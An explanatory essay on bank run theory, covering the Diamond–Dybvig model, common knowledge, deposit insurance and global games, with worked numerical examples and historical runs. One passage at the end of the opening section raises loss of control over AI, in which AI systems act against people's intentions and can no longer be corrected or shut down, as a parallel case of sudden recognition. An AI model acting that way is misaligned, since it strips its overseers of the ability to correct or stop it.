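# Bank Run Theory and Sudden Recognition: How Unnoticed Weakness Turns into Collective Panic

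## What a bank run is and why it can start without warning

A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw their money at once because each expects the others to do the same. Economists also use the word "run" for a rush out of a currency, an investment fund, or any other claim that many people hold and can cash in at will. Runs can destroy banks that would otherwise have survived, and the damage spreads to people who never had an account there. In the early 1930s, the United States lost half its banks in three years, many of them to runs. According to the Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022), the economist Ben Bernanke found that factors directly tied to failing banks explained most of the fall in output during the Great Depression. He shared the 2022 prize in economics with Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, whose 1983 model of a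 bank remains the standard account of why runs occur.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagined a flourishing American bank in 1932. On Monday all is calm. On Wednesday the bank's president notices two dozen factory workers queueing at the counters, days before their usual Saturday payday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. The queues grow, and by the end of Thursday the bank really is insolvent. Its loans are no worse than they were on Monday, but its depositors came to believe they would lose their money, and by rushing to withdraw it they caused the failure they feared. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predictions about Halley's comet do not affect its orbit.

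Something close to Merton's story happened in Japan in December 1973. Two schoolgirls on a train joked to a friend that her upcoming job at the Toyokawa Shinkin Bank, a small local lender, was dangerous, meaning that robbers might come. She asked a relative whether the bank was dangerous, the relative asked another, and within three days housewives in the town were telling each other that it was. Two days later a customer who knew nothing of the rumour telephoned from a cleaner's shop to order a withdrawal of 1.2 million yen for a routine payment. The owner's wife overheard the call, took it as confirmation, withdrew 1.8 million yen and helped to spread the story. Depositors eventually took out about 2 billion yen. To speed up withdrawals, the bank repaid principal first and left the interest for later, but people took the missing interest as a sign of trouble. They also mistook the police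 controlling the crowd for investigators. The Bank of Japan declared the bank sound and sent cash, which was displayed in a pile a metre high in front of the vault, and the rumour died over the following days.

### Illiquid and insolvent

A bank takes in deposits that savers can withdraw on any day and lends most of the money out for years at a time. A family with a mortgage can count on the lender not to demand the whole sum back next month, and a saver can still get money out when the car breaks down. Savers rarely all need their money on the same day, so the bank can keep a modest cash reserve and lend the rest.

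A bank is vulnerable because its loans are illiquid, meaning they are worth less if sold now than if held to maturity. Dybvig (2023), in *Multiple Equilibria*, gives the example of a loan to a developer whose shopping centre is half finished. The developer has spent the money on the building, and nobody will pay much for half a shopping centre. Selling the loan to another lender would not help much either, because the bank knows its borrowers far better than any buyer does, and a buyer will suspect that the bank is getting rid of its bad loans.

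Insolvency is different from a shortage of cash. An insolvent bank owes more than all its assets would bring in, even if it held them to maturity. The Federal Reserve's *What is the difference between a bank’s liquidity and its capital?* explains the distinction using a household. The money in a family's current account shows how easily it can pay this month's bills. Whether the family is solvent depends on whether everything it owns, including the house, is worth more than everything it owes. A family can own far more than it owes and still lack the cash to pay a bill.

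An invented example shows how the first condition can turn into the second. Suppose a hundred depositors have each put in $1,000, so the bank owes $100,000. It holds $15,000 in cash, and loans that will bring in $95,000 if it waits but only half of that if it sells them today. The bank is solvent, with $10,000 to spare. It can pay the first fifteen depositors who withdraw from its cash. To pay each one after that, it has to sell loans that would have brought in $2,000. After twenty-five withdrawals, it has $75,000 of loans left and owes exactly $75,000 to the remaining depositors. The twenty-sixth withdrawal makes it insolvent. If all hundred depositors withdraw, the bank can pay sixty-two of them in full and has only $500 left for the other thirty-eight.

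A depositor who knows these figures and thinks the others are about to withdraw does best to withdraw before them. The bank can therefore fail even if every depositor is calm and reasonable.

Suppose instead that the borrowers will never repay a fifth of what they owe. The loans will bring in $76,000. Together with the cash, that is less than the bank owes, so the bank is insolvent today whether or not anyone withdraws. Yet it can keep paying everyone who asks as long as most depositors leave their money in the bank. Whelan (2025), in *Liquidity and Solvency*, points out that an insolvent bank can still publish accounts that show positive capital (more assets than debts), because outsiders find it hard to judge how many of its borrowers will repay.

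The distinction is therefore harder to draw during a run than in theory. Most central banks lend in an emergency only to solvent firms, but *Solvency as a requirement for emergency liquidity support* (Rappaport and Vrbaski, 2025) notes that there is no universally accepted definition of solvency and that a firm's solvency may be in real doubt when markets are in distress. When the Swiss National Bank considered emergency support for Credit Suisse in 2023, it asked the Swiss financial regulator to confirm that the bank was solvent, and on that basis provided 168 billion francs. Ordinary depositors cannot ask a regulator for such confirmation, and much of what they can observe is how other depositors behave.

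### Why it can pay to do what others do

Each withdrawal from the invented bank leaves less for the remaining depositors, which gives them more reason to withdraw too. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that an action becomes more attractive to each person as more people take it. Dybvig compares it with buying a telephone, which is worth the money only if your friends have telephones too. Many choices work the other way. A shortcut, for example, becomes less appealing as more drivers find it, so the crowd tends to thin out instead of growing.

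An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing their own action alone. Dybvig's example is two people who, before mobile phones existed, arranged to meet in New York without settling on a place. If both go to Grand Central station, neither would gain by going elsewhere. The same is true if both go to the Empire State Building, so there are two equilibria, and a map of the city would not help the friends choose between them. Depositors at a bank with illiquid loans can be in a similar position, since it makes sense to stay put if the others stay put and to withdraw if the others withdraw. The friends have a good afternoon at either place, but a run leaves depositors as a group worse off, so an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome.

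Dybvig himself finds it unsatisfying that this idea does not explain how people could know which equilibrium everyone else has in mind. The theory allows for both a quiet bank and a run, but it does not yet explain when the first will give way to the second.

Part of the answer must lie in what economists call the fundamentals, the real strength of the bank apart from what people believe about it. Fundamentals matter even in a run that starts from a false rumour, because they determine how many withdrawals the bank can withstand. Even a strong bank may fail if enough people withdraw. If the loans in the invented bank were worth $90,000 instead of $95,000, the bank would still be solvent, but its margin would be gone after twenty withdrawals instead of twenty-five.

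### What each person sees, and what everyone knows

The rest of the explanation depends on whether people know what others know. A private signal is information that one person sees, while a public signal is information that everyone sees and knows the others see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class whose instructor is going to be late. Each student arrives knowing this, but each may think she is the only one who does. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student can now count on the others knowing too. The fact has become common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

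A puzzle in the same article shows how much this can change behaviour. Suppose three people at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces. Everyone can see the other faces but not their own, and nobody reaches for a napkin. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until every messy person has wiped their face. Each of the three already sees two messy faces, so they seem to learn nothing from the announcement. Nobody moves at the first bell. A lone messy diner would have seen only clean faces and wiped, so everyone can now infer that at least two people are messy. If there were exactly two, each would see only one other messy face and would wipe at the second bell. Nobody moves then either, so all three realise that they are messy and wipe their faces together at the third bell.

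A passer-by would see no reaction at the first two bells and then see all three people react at the third, without any news in between. The sauce was there from the start, and each of the three had seen it on two others. The cook's announcement gave them a shared starting point for drawing conclusions from each other's inaction.

Maier (2025), in *Steven Pinker — the problem with ‘common knowledge’*, reports that Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, counts bank runs among the many things that show the importance of common knowledge. That seems right but incomplete. Few depositors reason like the diners in the puzzle, and a run can start with much less than common knowledge, as long as each person expects a good number of others to withdraw. In Toyokawa, the rumour spread for days through private conversations, and the overheard telephone call was also a private signal, which the listener misread.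 A queue outside a bank, by contrast, is public, because everyone who joins it can see the others and knows that they can see it too.

### Condition, belief and action

All these cases involve the bank's real condition, what people privately believe about it, and what they do, which can change at quite different speeds. The Toyokawa bank's condition hardly changed before the run. Beliefs about it shifted over most of a week, and most of the withdrawals came in about two days.

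Supervisors found deficiencies in how Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to the technology sector, handled the risk of rising interest rates when they examined it in 2020, 2021 and 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the bank's failure. They issued a formal finding only in November 2022, and the bank failed before they had completed a planned downgrade of its rating. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it was selling securities and meant to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and management expected another $100 billion to go the day after. *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* puts the first day's withdrawals at a quarter of all deposits and those expected on the second at a further 62%. The state regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

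The deficiencies had been on the examiners' records for about three years before the two-day run. The announcement of 8 March was both bad news and public. Any depositor who read it could assume that others were reading it too, which may help explain why so many acted on the same day. Silicon Valley Bank's deficiencies were real, so rumour about a healthy bank does not explain every run. As at Toyokawa, however, the timing of the run is a poor guide to when the bank's condition changed, or whether it changed at all.

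Bank run theory, in the broad sense, is about the gaps between a bank's condition, what depositors believe about it and what they do. A weak bank can go on looking sound, and depositors who doubt it can leave their money there because everyone else does. Then, within hours, depositors can recognize the weakness and rush to withdraw their money.

Similar gaps can open around other dangers that people judge partly by watching one another. One is loss of control over artificial intelligence, in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down AI systems that act against their intentions. Recognition here means that the public or officials openly accept this danger as real, which is distinct from what any of them may privately believe. Would such recognition come suddenly, as a bank run does, after a long period of little apparent change? If so, would the suddenness help people respond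 together or hinder them?

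## The Diamond–Dybvig model: one bank, two stable outcomes

Economists had long known that banks suffer runs, but they had neglected to explain why banks offer contracts that leave them so exposed. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) offered an explanation in which the service that makes banks useful also makes runs possible. That paper is mostly algebra, but *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) retells it with a hundred depositors and numbers that a reader can check by hand.

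### What depositors gain

Each of the hundred people has one dollar to invest at date 0. The only investment turns a dollar into $2 at date 2, and anyone who stops it at date 1 gets only the original dollar back. The investment itself has no risk. Twenty-five of the hundred will need their money at date 1 and will have no use for it later, and the other seventy-five can wait until date 2. Everyone knows these proportions, but at date 0 nobody knows which group they will belong to. Economists call the people who can wait patient and the others impatient, though an impatient depositor may have an urgent need, such as a hospital bill.

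People who invest on their own end up with $1 if they turn out to be impatient and $2 if they turn out to be patient, which averages $1.75. They get the smaller sum just when their need is urgent. Insurance would help, but no insurer could check the claims. An insurer can verify hurricane damage, but anyone could claim a sudden wish to buy the classic car for sale down the street, which is one of Dybvig's examples.

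A bank can provide this insurance without checking who is impatient. It collects the $100, invests it all, and offers each depositor a choice between $1.28 at date 1 and $1.813 at date 2. If only the twenty-five impatient depositors withdraw at date 1, the bank stops $32 of its investment to pay them (25 × $1.28). The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which gives the other seventy-five depositors $1.813 each. Patient depositors have no reason to pretend to be impatient, because $1.813 is more than $1.28.

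The bank's average payout is only $1.68, seven cents less than the average from investing alone, so a person who cared only about the average would invest alone. Depositors who dislike risk enough will accept the lower average in return for smoother payouts. Diamond measures the benefit of having c dollars as 1 − 1/c, which rises more and more slowly as c grows, so an extra dollar matters more to someone who has little. By this measure, investing alone has an expected benefit of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375, compared with 0.391 for the bank's offer.

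The $1.28 comes from the same calculation. Each extra cent paid to the impatient costs the patient two cents, because the money would have doubled. The bank should raise the early payment until the gain to the impatient no longer justifies the loss to the patient. With Diamond's measure of benefit, this happens when the late payment is √2 times the early one. Only payments of $1.28 and $1.81 meet this condition and use up exactly what the bank has.

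The model also allows for a cash reserve. Suppose that stopping the investment early returned only 50 cents on the dollar. Knowing that twenty-five people will withdraw early, the bank could keep $32 in cash, invest $68, and make the same payments as before. A lone saver cannot copy this, since he will need either all his money early or none of it. To have 90 cents at date 1, he must accept at most $1.20 at date 2, while a bank that paid 90 cents at date 1 could pay $2.07 at date 2.

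### When waiting stops paying

The bank cannot tell which depositors are patient. It has to pay $1.28 to whoever asks at date 1, in order of arrival, until it has nothing left. Under this rule, which economists call sequential service, what a depositor receives may depend on her place in the queue but not on what the people behind her do.

Let f be the fraction of depositors who withdraw at date 1. For every dollar it took in, the bank pays out 1.28f and leaves 1 − 1.28f invested. That sum doubles, and the fraction 1 − f who waited share it equally. Each of them therefore receives

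(1 − 1.28f) × 2 / (1 − f).

| Withdrawals at date 1 | Payment at date 2 to each depositor who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as it pays more than $1.28. Setting the expression equal to 1.28 gives 2 − 2.56f = 1.28 − 1.28f, so f = 0.72/1.28 = 0.5625. A patient depositor therefore does slightly better by waiting if there are fifty-six withdrawals, but slightly worse if there are fifty-seven. Twenty-five of those withdrawals come from people who need the money, so waiting becomes the worse choice once thirty-two of the seventy-five patient depositors join them. Seventy-nine withdrawals would require $101.12, which is more than the bank has.

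The depositors all decide at the same time, so each has to act on a forecast of f. Two outcomes are equilibria, and in each the forecast comes true. If they all expect twenty-five withdrawals, the patient depositors wait and only twenty-five withdraw. If they all expect everyone to withdraw, they all do, because waiting would bring nothing.

In the run, the bank pays seventy-eight people in full, gives its last 16 cents to the next, and has nothing left for the other twenty-one. The average payment is $1. Without the bank, each of the hundred could have had $1 for certain at date 1, and the patient ones $2 at date 2. A run therefore leaves the depositors worse off than if the bank had never existed. It also interrupts productive investment, because borrowers have to abandon unfinished projects when the bank calls in its loans. Diamond and Dybvig considered this the main way runs harm an economy.

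Both equilibria also survive small disturbances. If some patient depositors grow nervous and expect twenty-seven withdrawals instead of twenty-five, waiting would still pay $1.79, so they stay put. If they instead expect ninety-seven people to withdraw and three to stay, the bank would still be empty by date 2, so they withdraw. Dybvig compares a stable equilibrium to a ball resting in a hollow, which rolls back after a small push. The model has two hollows, with a ridge between them at 56.25 withdrawals. A ball balanced on the ridge would be a third equilibrium, in which patient depositors are indifferent and choose at random, but the slightest push would end it, and Diamond and Dybvig set it aside.

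In the model, a quiet bank can fail abruptly. The number of withdrawals depositors expect could rise gradually from twenty-five to fifty without giving any patient depositor a reason to withdraw early. Once it passed a threshold between fifty-six and fifty-seven, all of them would have a reason to. Someone who watched only actual withdrawals would see no change until the run began. However, depositors in the model choose only once, so this gradual worsening is an interpretation of the model, which does not describe how expectations change over months or years.

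A bank could rule out runs by paying only $1 at date 1. Those who waited would then receive (1 − f) × 2 / (1 − f) = $2 however many withdrew. But depositors could get the same returns by investing alone, so the bank would be of no use to them. Diamond and Dybvig show that any early payment above $1 makes a run possible. The lower the payment, the more withdrawals patient depositors must expect before they want to withdraw too. At $1.10 they must expect at least eighty-two, compared with fifty-seven at $1.28.

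### What could start a run

For an unexpected run to start, many depositors must go from expecting twenty-five withdrawals to expecting more than fifty-six, and they must do so together. Diamond concludes that this requires a trigger that all or nearly all depositors see and believe the others see. Diamond and Dybvig's examples include a bad earnings report, a visible run at another bank and a gloomy government forecast.

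A false news story can start a run even among depositors who don't believe it. A depositor who knows that a newspaper story about her bank is wrong still has to guess how many other readers will act on it. If she guesses sixty, she can expect $1.16 for waiting and $1.28 for withdrawing. Knowing the truth about the bank doesn't change those amounts, so she withdraws. Anyone who sees her do so may take it as a sign that the story was right. Depositors could run even if all of them knew the story was false, as long as each thought the others believed it.

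In the extreme case, the event that triggers a run has no bearing on the bank. Economists call this a sunspot, a term from David Cass and Karl Shell for any chance event that everyone observes and that doesn't directly change anyone's payoff. If all depositors believe that a large sunspot means a run, a large sunspot will cause one. Dybvig stresses that if even an irrelevant event can decide which equilibrium comes about, a relevant one certainly can.

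Sunspots also explain how a run can happen in the original model even though people choose whether to deposit. If they knew a run was coming, nobody would deposit, and there could be no run. If a run follows only from some rare event, people will still deposit at least part of their wealth, because they benefit from the bank the rest of the time. The model can therefore accommodate runs that are uncommon, as real ones are.

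Diamond concludes from this that a bank is safer if its depositors are a mixed group who do not all follow the same news. He also advises having a large lobby or fast tellers, since passers-by may mistake a queue on the pavement for a run. Once a run has begun, he says, the bank must convince depositors that the run will stop, and each of them must also know that the others are convinced. The pile of banknotes at Toyokawa may have helped because everyone in the crowd could see the others looking at it.

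The start of the Toyokawa run fits Diamond's argument less well, because the rumour spread through private conversations. Diamond assumes that people choose at the same moment, so his depositors need a common signal to move together. When people act one after another and learn what some of the others have done, expectations of a run may build gradually. A public event is the easiest way to shift depositors from the stable outcome without a run to the one with a run, but probably not the only way.

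### Stopping withdrawals

The simplest defence against a run is for the bank to stop turning deposits into cash for a time, which economists call suspension of convertibility. Suppose the bank announces that it will serve the first twenty-five people at date 1 and then close its counters. It will then always have $68 invested, and everyone who is still a depositor at date 2 will get $1.813. Waiting is therefore best for a patient depositor, whatever she expects the others to do.

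Diamond and Dybvig show that the bank can set the limit anywhere between the number of people in real need and the tipping point, which in the example is from twenty-five to fifty-six withdrawals. Even after fifty-six withdrawals, the people who waited would still get $1.29. Since patient depositors have no reason to join a run, only the twenty-five impatient ones withdraw, and the bank never has to enforce the limit.

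The limit works only if depositors believe in it. According to Diamond, the difficulty is convincing them that the bank will suspend withdrawals at the right time. If they suspect that it will keep paying past the fifty-sixth withdrawal, they have the same reason to hurry as before.

The problem is harder when nobody can predict how many depositors will need their money early. Suppose that after a bad harvest seventy of the hundred depositors need their money at date 1. If the bank stops paying after fifty-six withdrawals, the other fourteen must wait until date 2, when the money is no use to them. If the bank pays all seventy, those who wait can expect only 69 cents each, so the thirty patient depositors will want to withdraw too. The bank can't tell a bad harvest from a panic, because it sees a long queue in both cases.

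Before deposit insurance, American banks regularly suspended payments. Diamond and Dybvig quote the historians Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who found that suspensions cut runs short but that people who lived through them thought them "anything but a satisfactory solution". Friedman and Schwartz also argued that the young Federal Reserve may have worsened the runs of the 1930s by keeping banks from suspending payments. The week-long national closure that followed was more severe than any earlier suspension. Dybvig had long regarded such closures as wholly bad, partly because depositors who expect one may rush to withdraw their money first. He softened this view a little after hearing Bernanke describe the 1930s closure as a useful fresh start.

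An ordinary company that funds a long project with short-term loans faces a similar danger. It needs its lenders to renew the loans, and each lender may refuse if she expects the others to refuse. Bankruptcy law then protects the company much as suspending withdrawals protects a bank, by stopping creditors from collecting while the company keeps operating.

### Insurance and emergency lending

Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to withdraw first, without suspending withdrawals. In the example, an outside guarantor would promise $1.28 to everyone who withdraws at date 1 and $1.813 to everyone who waits, regardless of how many choose each. If all hundred depositors withdrew at date 1, the bank would owe $128 but have only $100, so the guarantor would have to supply the other $28. A private insurer would need to hold that much in reserve, or it might itself fail in the run.

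A government can raise the money through taxes. The bank has to pay the tenth person in the queue without knowing whether there are fifteen people behind her or ninety, but a government can wait until the withdrawals are over, count them, and then tax the money people have received. In Diamond and Dybvig's scheme, if more people withdraw than could possibly be in need, the tax cuts each early withdrawal to $1 and the proceeds go back into the bank. Anyone who waited would then receive $2. Patient depositors do not run because they do better by waiting, whatever the others do. When the number in need is known, the government must have the power to collect the tax but never has to use it.

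This result assumes that the bank must pay people in the order they come, while the government can take money back later. The economist Neil Wallace questioned this assumption. He showed that deposit insurance of this kind is not feasible if the first-come, first-served rule also binds the government. Real governments can tax people after they have withdrawn, so his objection affects the theory's tidiness more than its use as a guide to policy. But it does show how much the insurance depends on the power to tax.

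The insurance creates a problem that the original model leaves out. The model assumes a riskless investment, whereas managers of real banks can choose riskier ones, and outsiders will not always notice. Once the government has guaranteed the deposits, depositors have little reason to care how the bank uses their money, so the managers can gamble with it. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Diamond and Dybvig raised the problem in their conclusion and thought that insurance would probably still be desirable if it came with regulation. They added that the government can insure depositors and still punish a failed bank's owners, directors and officers.

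Most deposit insurance covers each depositor only up to a limit, and Dybvig thinks this gives up much of the benefit. His example is the failure of Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank. Many of its uninsured depositors ran, and regulators then covered most of their deposits anyway. The public bore the cost of full insurance, but the promise came too late to prevent the disruption.

A central bank can also act as lender of last resort, lending to banks that cannot get cash elsewhere or buying their assets for more than an early sale would bring. In the model, this can do exactly what deposit insurance does, because the assets are riskless and the central bank cannot lose by helping. With risky assets, it faces a dilemma. If it always helps, banks have reason to take risks together, since it will have to rescue them together. Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 example was banks that borrow short-term,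 lend long-term and leave themselves exposed to changes in interest rates. If the central bank decides case by case, depositors have to guess whether it will help, and their doubts can start a run. Dybvig ranks deposit insurance above emergency lending for this reason, though he grants that an insurance fund can lack credibility too.

### Would a better contract prevent runs?

Diamond and Dybvig's bank pays the seventieth person in the queue $1.28, the same as the first. A bank might instead pay less when more people ask to withdraw. Green and Lin (1996) argued in *Implementing Efficient Allocations in a Model of Financial Intermediation* that this would eliminate runs.

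Suppose first that the bank can hear from everyone before it pays anyone. It counts the requests and divides its money in the best way for that number, which makes the late payment √2 times the early one. With twenty-five requests it pays $1.28 and $1.81, as before. With fifty it pays about $1.17 and $1.66. With ninety-nine, each person who withdraws early gets barely more than $1, and the one who waits gets about $1.42. Waiting pays about 41% more than withdrawing at every level of demand, so a patient depositor has no reason to run, even if she expects everybody else to. Green and Lin described Diamond and Dybvig's contract as, in a sense, incomplete.

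A real bank has to pay people as they arrive, and Green and Lin allowed for that as well. In this version every depositor contacts the bank at date 1, even if only to report that she can wait, and each knows what time it is when she does so. The argument works backwards from closing time. A patient depositor who arrives in the last second is almost certainly the last, so she need not fear that later arrivals will drain the bank. Whatever remains will grow, and she does best to tell the truth and leave her money in. A patient depositor who arrives a second earlier knows that anyone behind her will be truthful, so she is truthful too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival, so no run occurs.

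In *Equilibrium Bank Runs* (Peck and Shell, 2003), depositors no longer know their place in the queue when they decide whether to withdraw. Those who do not want money stay at home, as most people would. The bank can still vary its payments with the number of people it has already served. Peck and Shell found cases in which the contract that is best if no run occurs also allows a run.

Their simplest case has two depositors, who put in 3 units each. Each has an even chance of being impatient, and the investment grows by only 5% if it is left in the bank. Under the best contract, the first person to withdraw gets 3.1481 and the second gets 2.8519. A patient depositor who is sure that the other will withdraw gets 2.9945 if she waits. If she withdraws too, she is equally likely to be first or second, so she gets 3 on average. The difference is tiny, but it favours withdrawing even after allowing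 for her dislike of risk, so each depositor runs because she expects the other to.

The bank could prevent this by cutting the first payment from 3.1481 to 3.1463, which would leave depositors slightly worse off in calm times. Peck and Shell calculated when this would be worthwhile. Depositors are better off with the fragile contract if the probability that a sunspot sets off a run is below 0.008848 (about 0.9%), and with the run-proof contract if it is higher. On this account, a bank that is open to runs need not be badly designed, since its depositors may have accepted a small risk of collapse in return for better terms the rest of the time.

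Peck and Shell's example is delicate, and it gives patient and impatient depositors different preferences, which left some doubt about what caused the run. Ennis and Keister (2008), in *Run Equilibria in a Model of Financial Intermediation*, removed that doubt by building a similar example with Green and Lin's own preferences. The run was still possible, so the missing information about the queue must be responsible for it. They then restored depositors' knowledge of the queue and found two other ways a run could happen. In one, contacting the bank takes some effort, so patient depositors don't report that they can wait. In the other, depositors' needs are linked, so that one person's need makes another's less likely. A patient depositor who withdraws then misleads the bank into expecting less need among the people still to come. The bank keeps too little for those who wait, which gives others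 a reason to withdraw as well. In both cases only some of the depositors run.

Green and Lin's objection therefore refutes the claim that any bank with illiquid assets must be open to runs, but it gives little reassurance about actual banks. Peck and Shell note that such elaborate contracts do not seem to exist in practice, and few depositors know how many people are ahead of them or will come after. The original model still supports a narrower claim, that runs are possible when depositors must act before they can find out what the others are doing and the bank must pay them before it can find out why they are withdrawing.

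### A sound bank with no known chance of failure

The bank in the model is perfectly sound. Its assets are worth $200 if it holds them to date 2, and every depositor knows this. Dybvig defends this assumption, which critics have called unrealistic, as "a feature, not a bug". Everyone already understood that bad loans can make a bank fail, and he and Diamond wanted to show that a bank can fail even when its loans are perfect.

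The model explains sudden panic but not how weakness stays hidden or why people who know of it do not act, because nothing is wrong with the bank it describes. It leaves out examiners who record deficiencies for three years, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank, and depositors who suspect a problem and keep quiet. *Why Banks Fail* (Clifford, 2025) reports research that casts serious doubt on the idea that panic alone has commonly brought down healthy banks.

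Some economists have argued that self-fulfilling panic cannot explain bank runs, because runs tend to come when the economy is doing badly and a sunspot should be as likely in good years as in bad. Ennis (2003), in *Economic Fundamentals and Bank Runs*, answers that reasonable theories of self-fulfilling runs can account for this pattern. Diamond's figures suggest one way. Suppose the bank has promised $1.28 as before, but bad times mean that each dollar invested will grow only to $1.50. With twenty-five withdrawals, those who wait get $1.36, so calm is still an equilibrium. But the tipping point falls from 56.25 withdrawals to about 34. Ten nervous patient depositors are now enough to start a run, rather than thirty-two, so the bank could fail in a scare it would have survived in a good year.

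Even so, the model does not give the probability of a run in either year. Calm and panic are both possible, and something outside the model determines which occurs. To calculate how much risk depositors should accept, Peck and Shell had to assume a probability that a sunspot would set off a run, and they noted that other assumptions would be just as consistent with rational behaviour. Dybvig also concedes that real runs, when studied in detail, do not look much like the theory's simple equilibria, although he thinks that several markets in the 2008 crisis did.

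A model that gives no probability of a run is hard to test, because whether a bank fails or survives, the explanation is that depositors expected it to. Regulators also can't use the model to distinguish a bank that is nearly certain to survive from one that is nearly certain to fail, if both outcomes are possible for each bank. Mitkov (2025) addresses this within the sunspot approach by letting each depositor see the sunspot with a very small private error, and shows when that is enough to produce a single probability of a run. Other economists have instead added the small private error to what depositors see of the bank's real strength, so that fundamentals determine whether a run happens.

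## Global games: how small doubts fix the point of collapse

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, depositors all know exactly how sound their bank is, and in equilibrium each is also certain what the others will do. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, trace the two outcomes of such models, calm and panic, to these assumptions, which economists had made to keep the mathematics manageable. When people share exactly the same information, they can all switch from calm to panic even though the facts haven't changed.

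A global game is a coordination game in which each player sees the fundamentals with a small private error. One depositor might think the bank is slightly stronger than it is, another slightly weaker, and neither knows exactly what the other has seen. Even tiny errors can leave only one equilibrium. The bank then collapses if its fundamentals are below a certain level, called the run threshold, and survives if they are above it. The run threshold is a level of strength, unlike the tipping point of 0.5625 in Diamond's bank, which was a share of depositors.

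### Reasoning inward from the extremes

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Carlsson and van Damme studied two-player games with two actions each. In one of their examples, which Morris and Shin retell, two people decide separately whether to invest in a project of strength θ. If both invest, each gets θ. Someone who invests alone gets θ − 1, and someone who stays out gets nothing.

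Each person does best to invest when θ is above 1 and to stay out when θ is below 0, whatever the other does. Between 0 and 1, each wants to do what the other does. At θ = 0.6, for example, each gains 0.6 if both invest, but a lone investor loses 0.4. If both know θ, there are two equilibria throughout this range, one where both invest and one where both stay out, just as there are two in Diamond and Dybvig's bank.

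Suppose instead that each person sees only her own estimate of θ and had no idea of its value beforehand. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two-thirds of them are smaller than 0.1. Someone whose estimate is below 0 stays out, because she expects to lose money even with a partner. Someone whose estimate is 0.05 would invest if she were sure of a partner, but there is a 36% chance that the other person's estimate is below 0, in which case the other will certainly stay out. A 36% risk of losing 1 outweighs an expected gain of 0.05, so she stays out too.

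By the same calculation, nobody with an estimate below about 0.15 will invest. Both players can work this out, so each now knows that the other will stay out below 0.15, and not just below 0. That makes investing unattractive up to about 0.25. Further rounds of this reasoning raise the limit to 0.31, 0.36 and 0.40. The same reasoning also lowers a limit from the top. Anyone with an estimate above 1 invests, so investing is worthwhile above 0.85, then above 0.75, 0.69 and so on. The two limits meet at 0.5, so each player invests if her estimate is higher than that and stays out if it is lower.

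They meet at 0.5 because a person whose estimate is exactly 0.5 thinks the other person's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. She expects to gain 0.5 from the project and has a one-half chance of losing 1, so she is indifferent. Smaller errors would make the steps shorter and more numerous but would not move the meeting point. The outcome depends on the extreme cases that start the chain being possible, even if they almost never occur.

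A game's only equilibrium can still be a bad one. If θ is 0.3 and the errors are tiny, both people can be almost certain that they would each gain 0.3 by investing together, yet both stay out. Carlsson and van Damme proved that, in games with two players and two actions, as the errors shrink towards zero, this reasoning leaves only the equilibrium that is safer to play when one is unsure of the other player. In a symmetric game like this one, both players choose the action that does better if the other is equally likely to choose either action.

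Hardly anyone reasons through so many rounds, but Morris and Shin point out that a much simpler procedure leads to the same choice. A player can take her estimate at face value, assume that the share of other players who invest is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. With many players, this rule again gives a cutoff of 0.5. Morris and Shin call such beliefs Laplacian, after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who suggested treating unknown possibilities as equally likely.

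### When speculators attack a currency

*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) applies this reasoning to a government that holds its currency above the rate the market would set. Speculators can attack by selling borrowed currency, hoping to buy it back more cheaply after a devaluation. Attacking costs them money whether or not it succeeds. Defending the currency costs the government more as more speculators attack, and less as the economy gets stronger.

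Morris and Shin divide the fundamentals into three ranges. The currency is unstable in the lowest range, where the government would abandon the peg even if nobody attacked. It is stable in the highest range, where a devaluation would be too small to cover the cost of attacking. In the middle range it is "ripe for attack", because the government would hold out against a few speculators but not against all of them. By most accounts, European currencies had been in the middle range for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso had been there for perhaps a year before its crisis. Earlier theory could not explain why the attacks came when they did.

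With small private errors, the middle range splits at a single point, below which enough speculators always attack and above which too few do. A currency can therefore be ripe for attack in the older sense for years without any danger of an attack, then collapse after one more small decline. This explains the timing only if speculators decide afresh at each level of the fundamentals. According to *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007), when speculators can attack repeatedly and learn from earlier attempts, the fundamentals may predict whether the currency will eventually fall but not when.

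The errors have this effect because they destroy common knowledge. Suppose a currency's strength runs from 0 to 100, the government will abandon it below 20, and nobody's estimate is ever wrong by more than 1. If the true strength is 30, all estimates lie between 29 and 31, so everyone knows that the currency is not doomed. Someone whose estimate is 29 knows that nobody else's is below 27, so she knows that the others know this too. But each further layer of "everyone knows that everyone knows" requires estimates 2 points higher. At a strength of 30, five layers hold and the sixth fails. Some layer always fails, however strong the currency is and however small the errors are.

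Morris and Shin infer that a crisis can begin with news that no investor thinks important in itself. Many commentators blamed the Mexican crisis of 1994 partly on rumours of political trouble in the state of Chiapas. Like the false newspaper story in Diamond's account, such rumours could matter even if every investor believed the peso was sound. But in a global game, they can cause a collapse only if the fundamentals are already weak enough.

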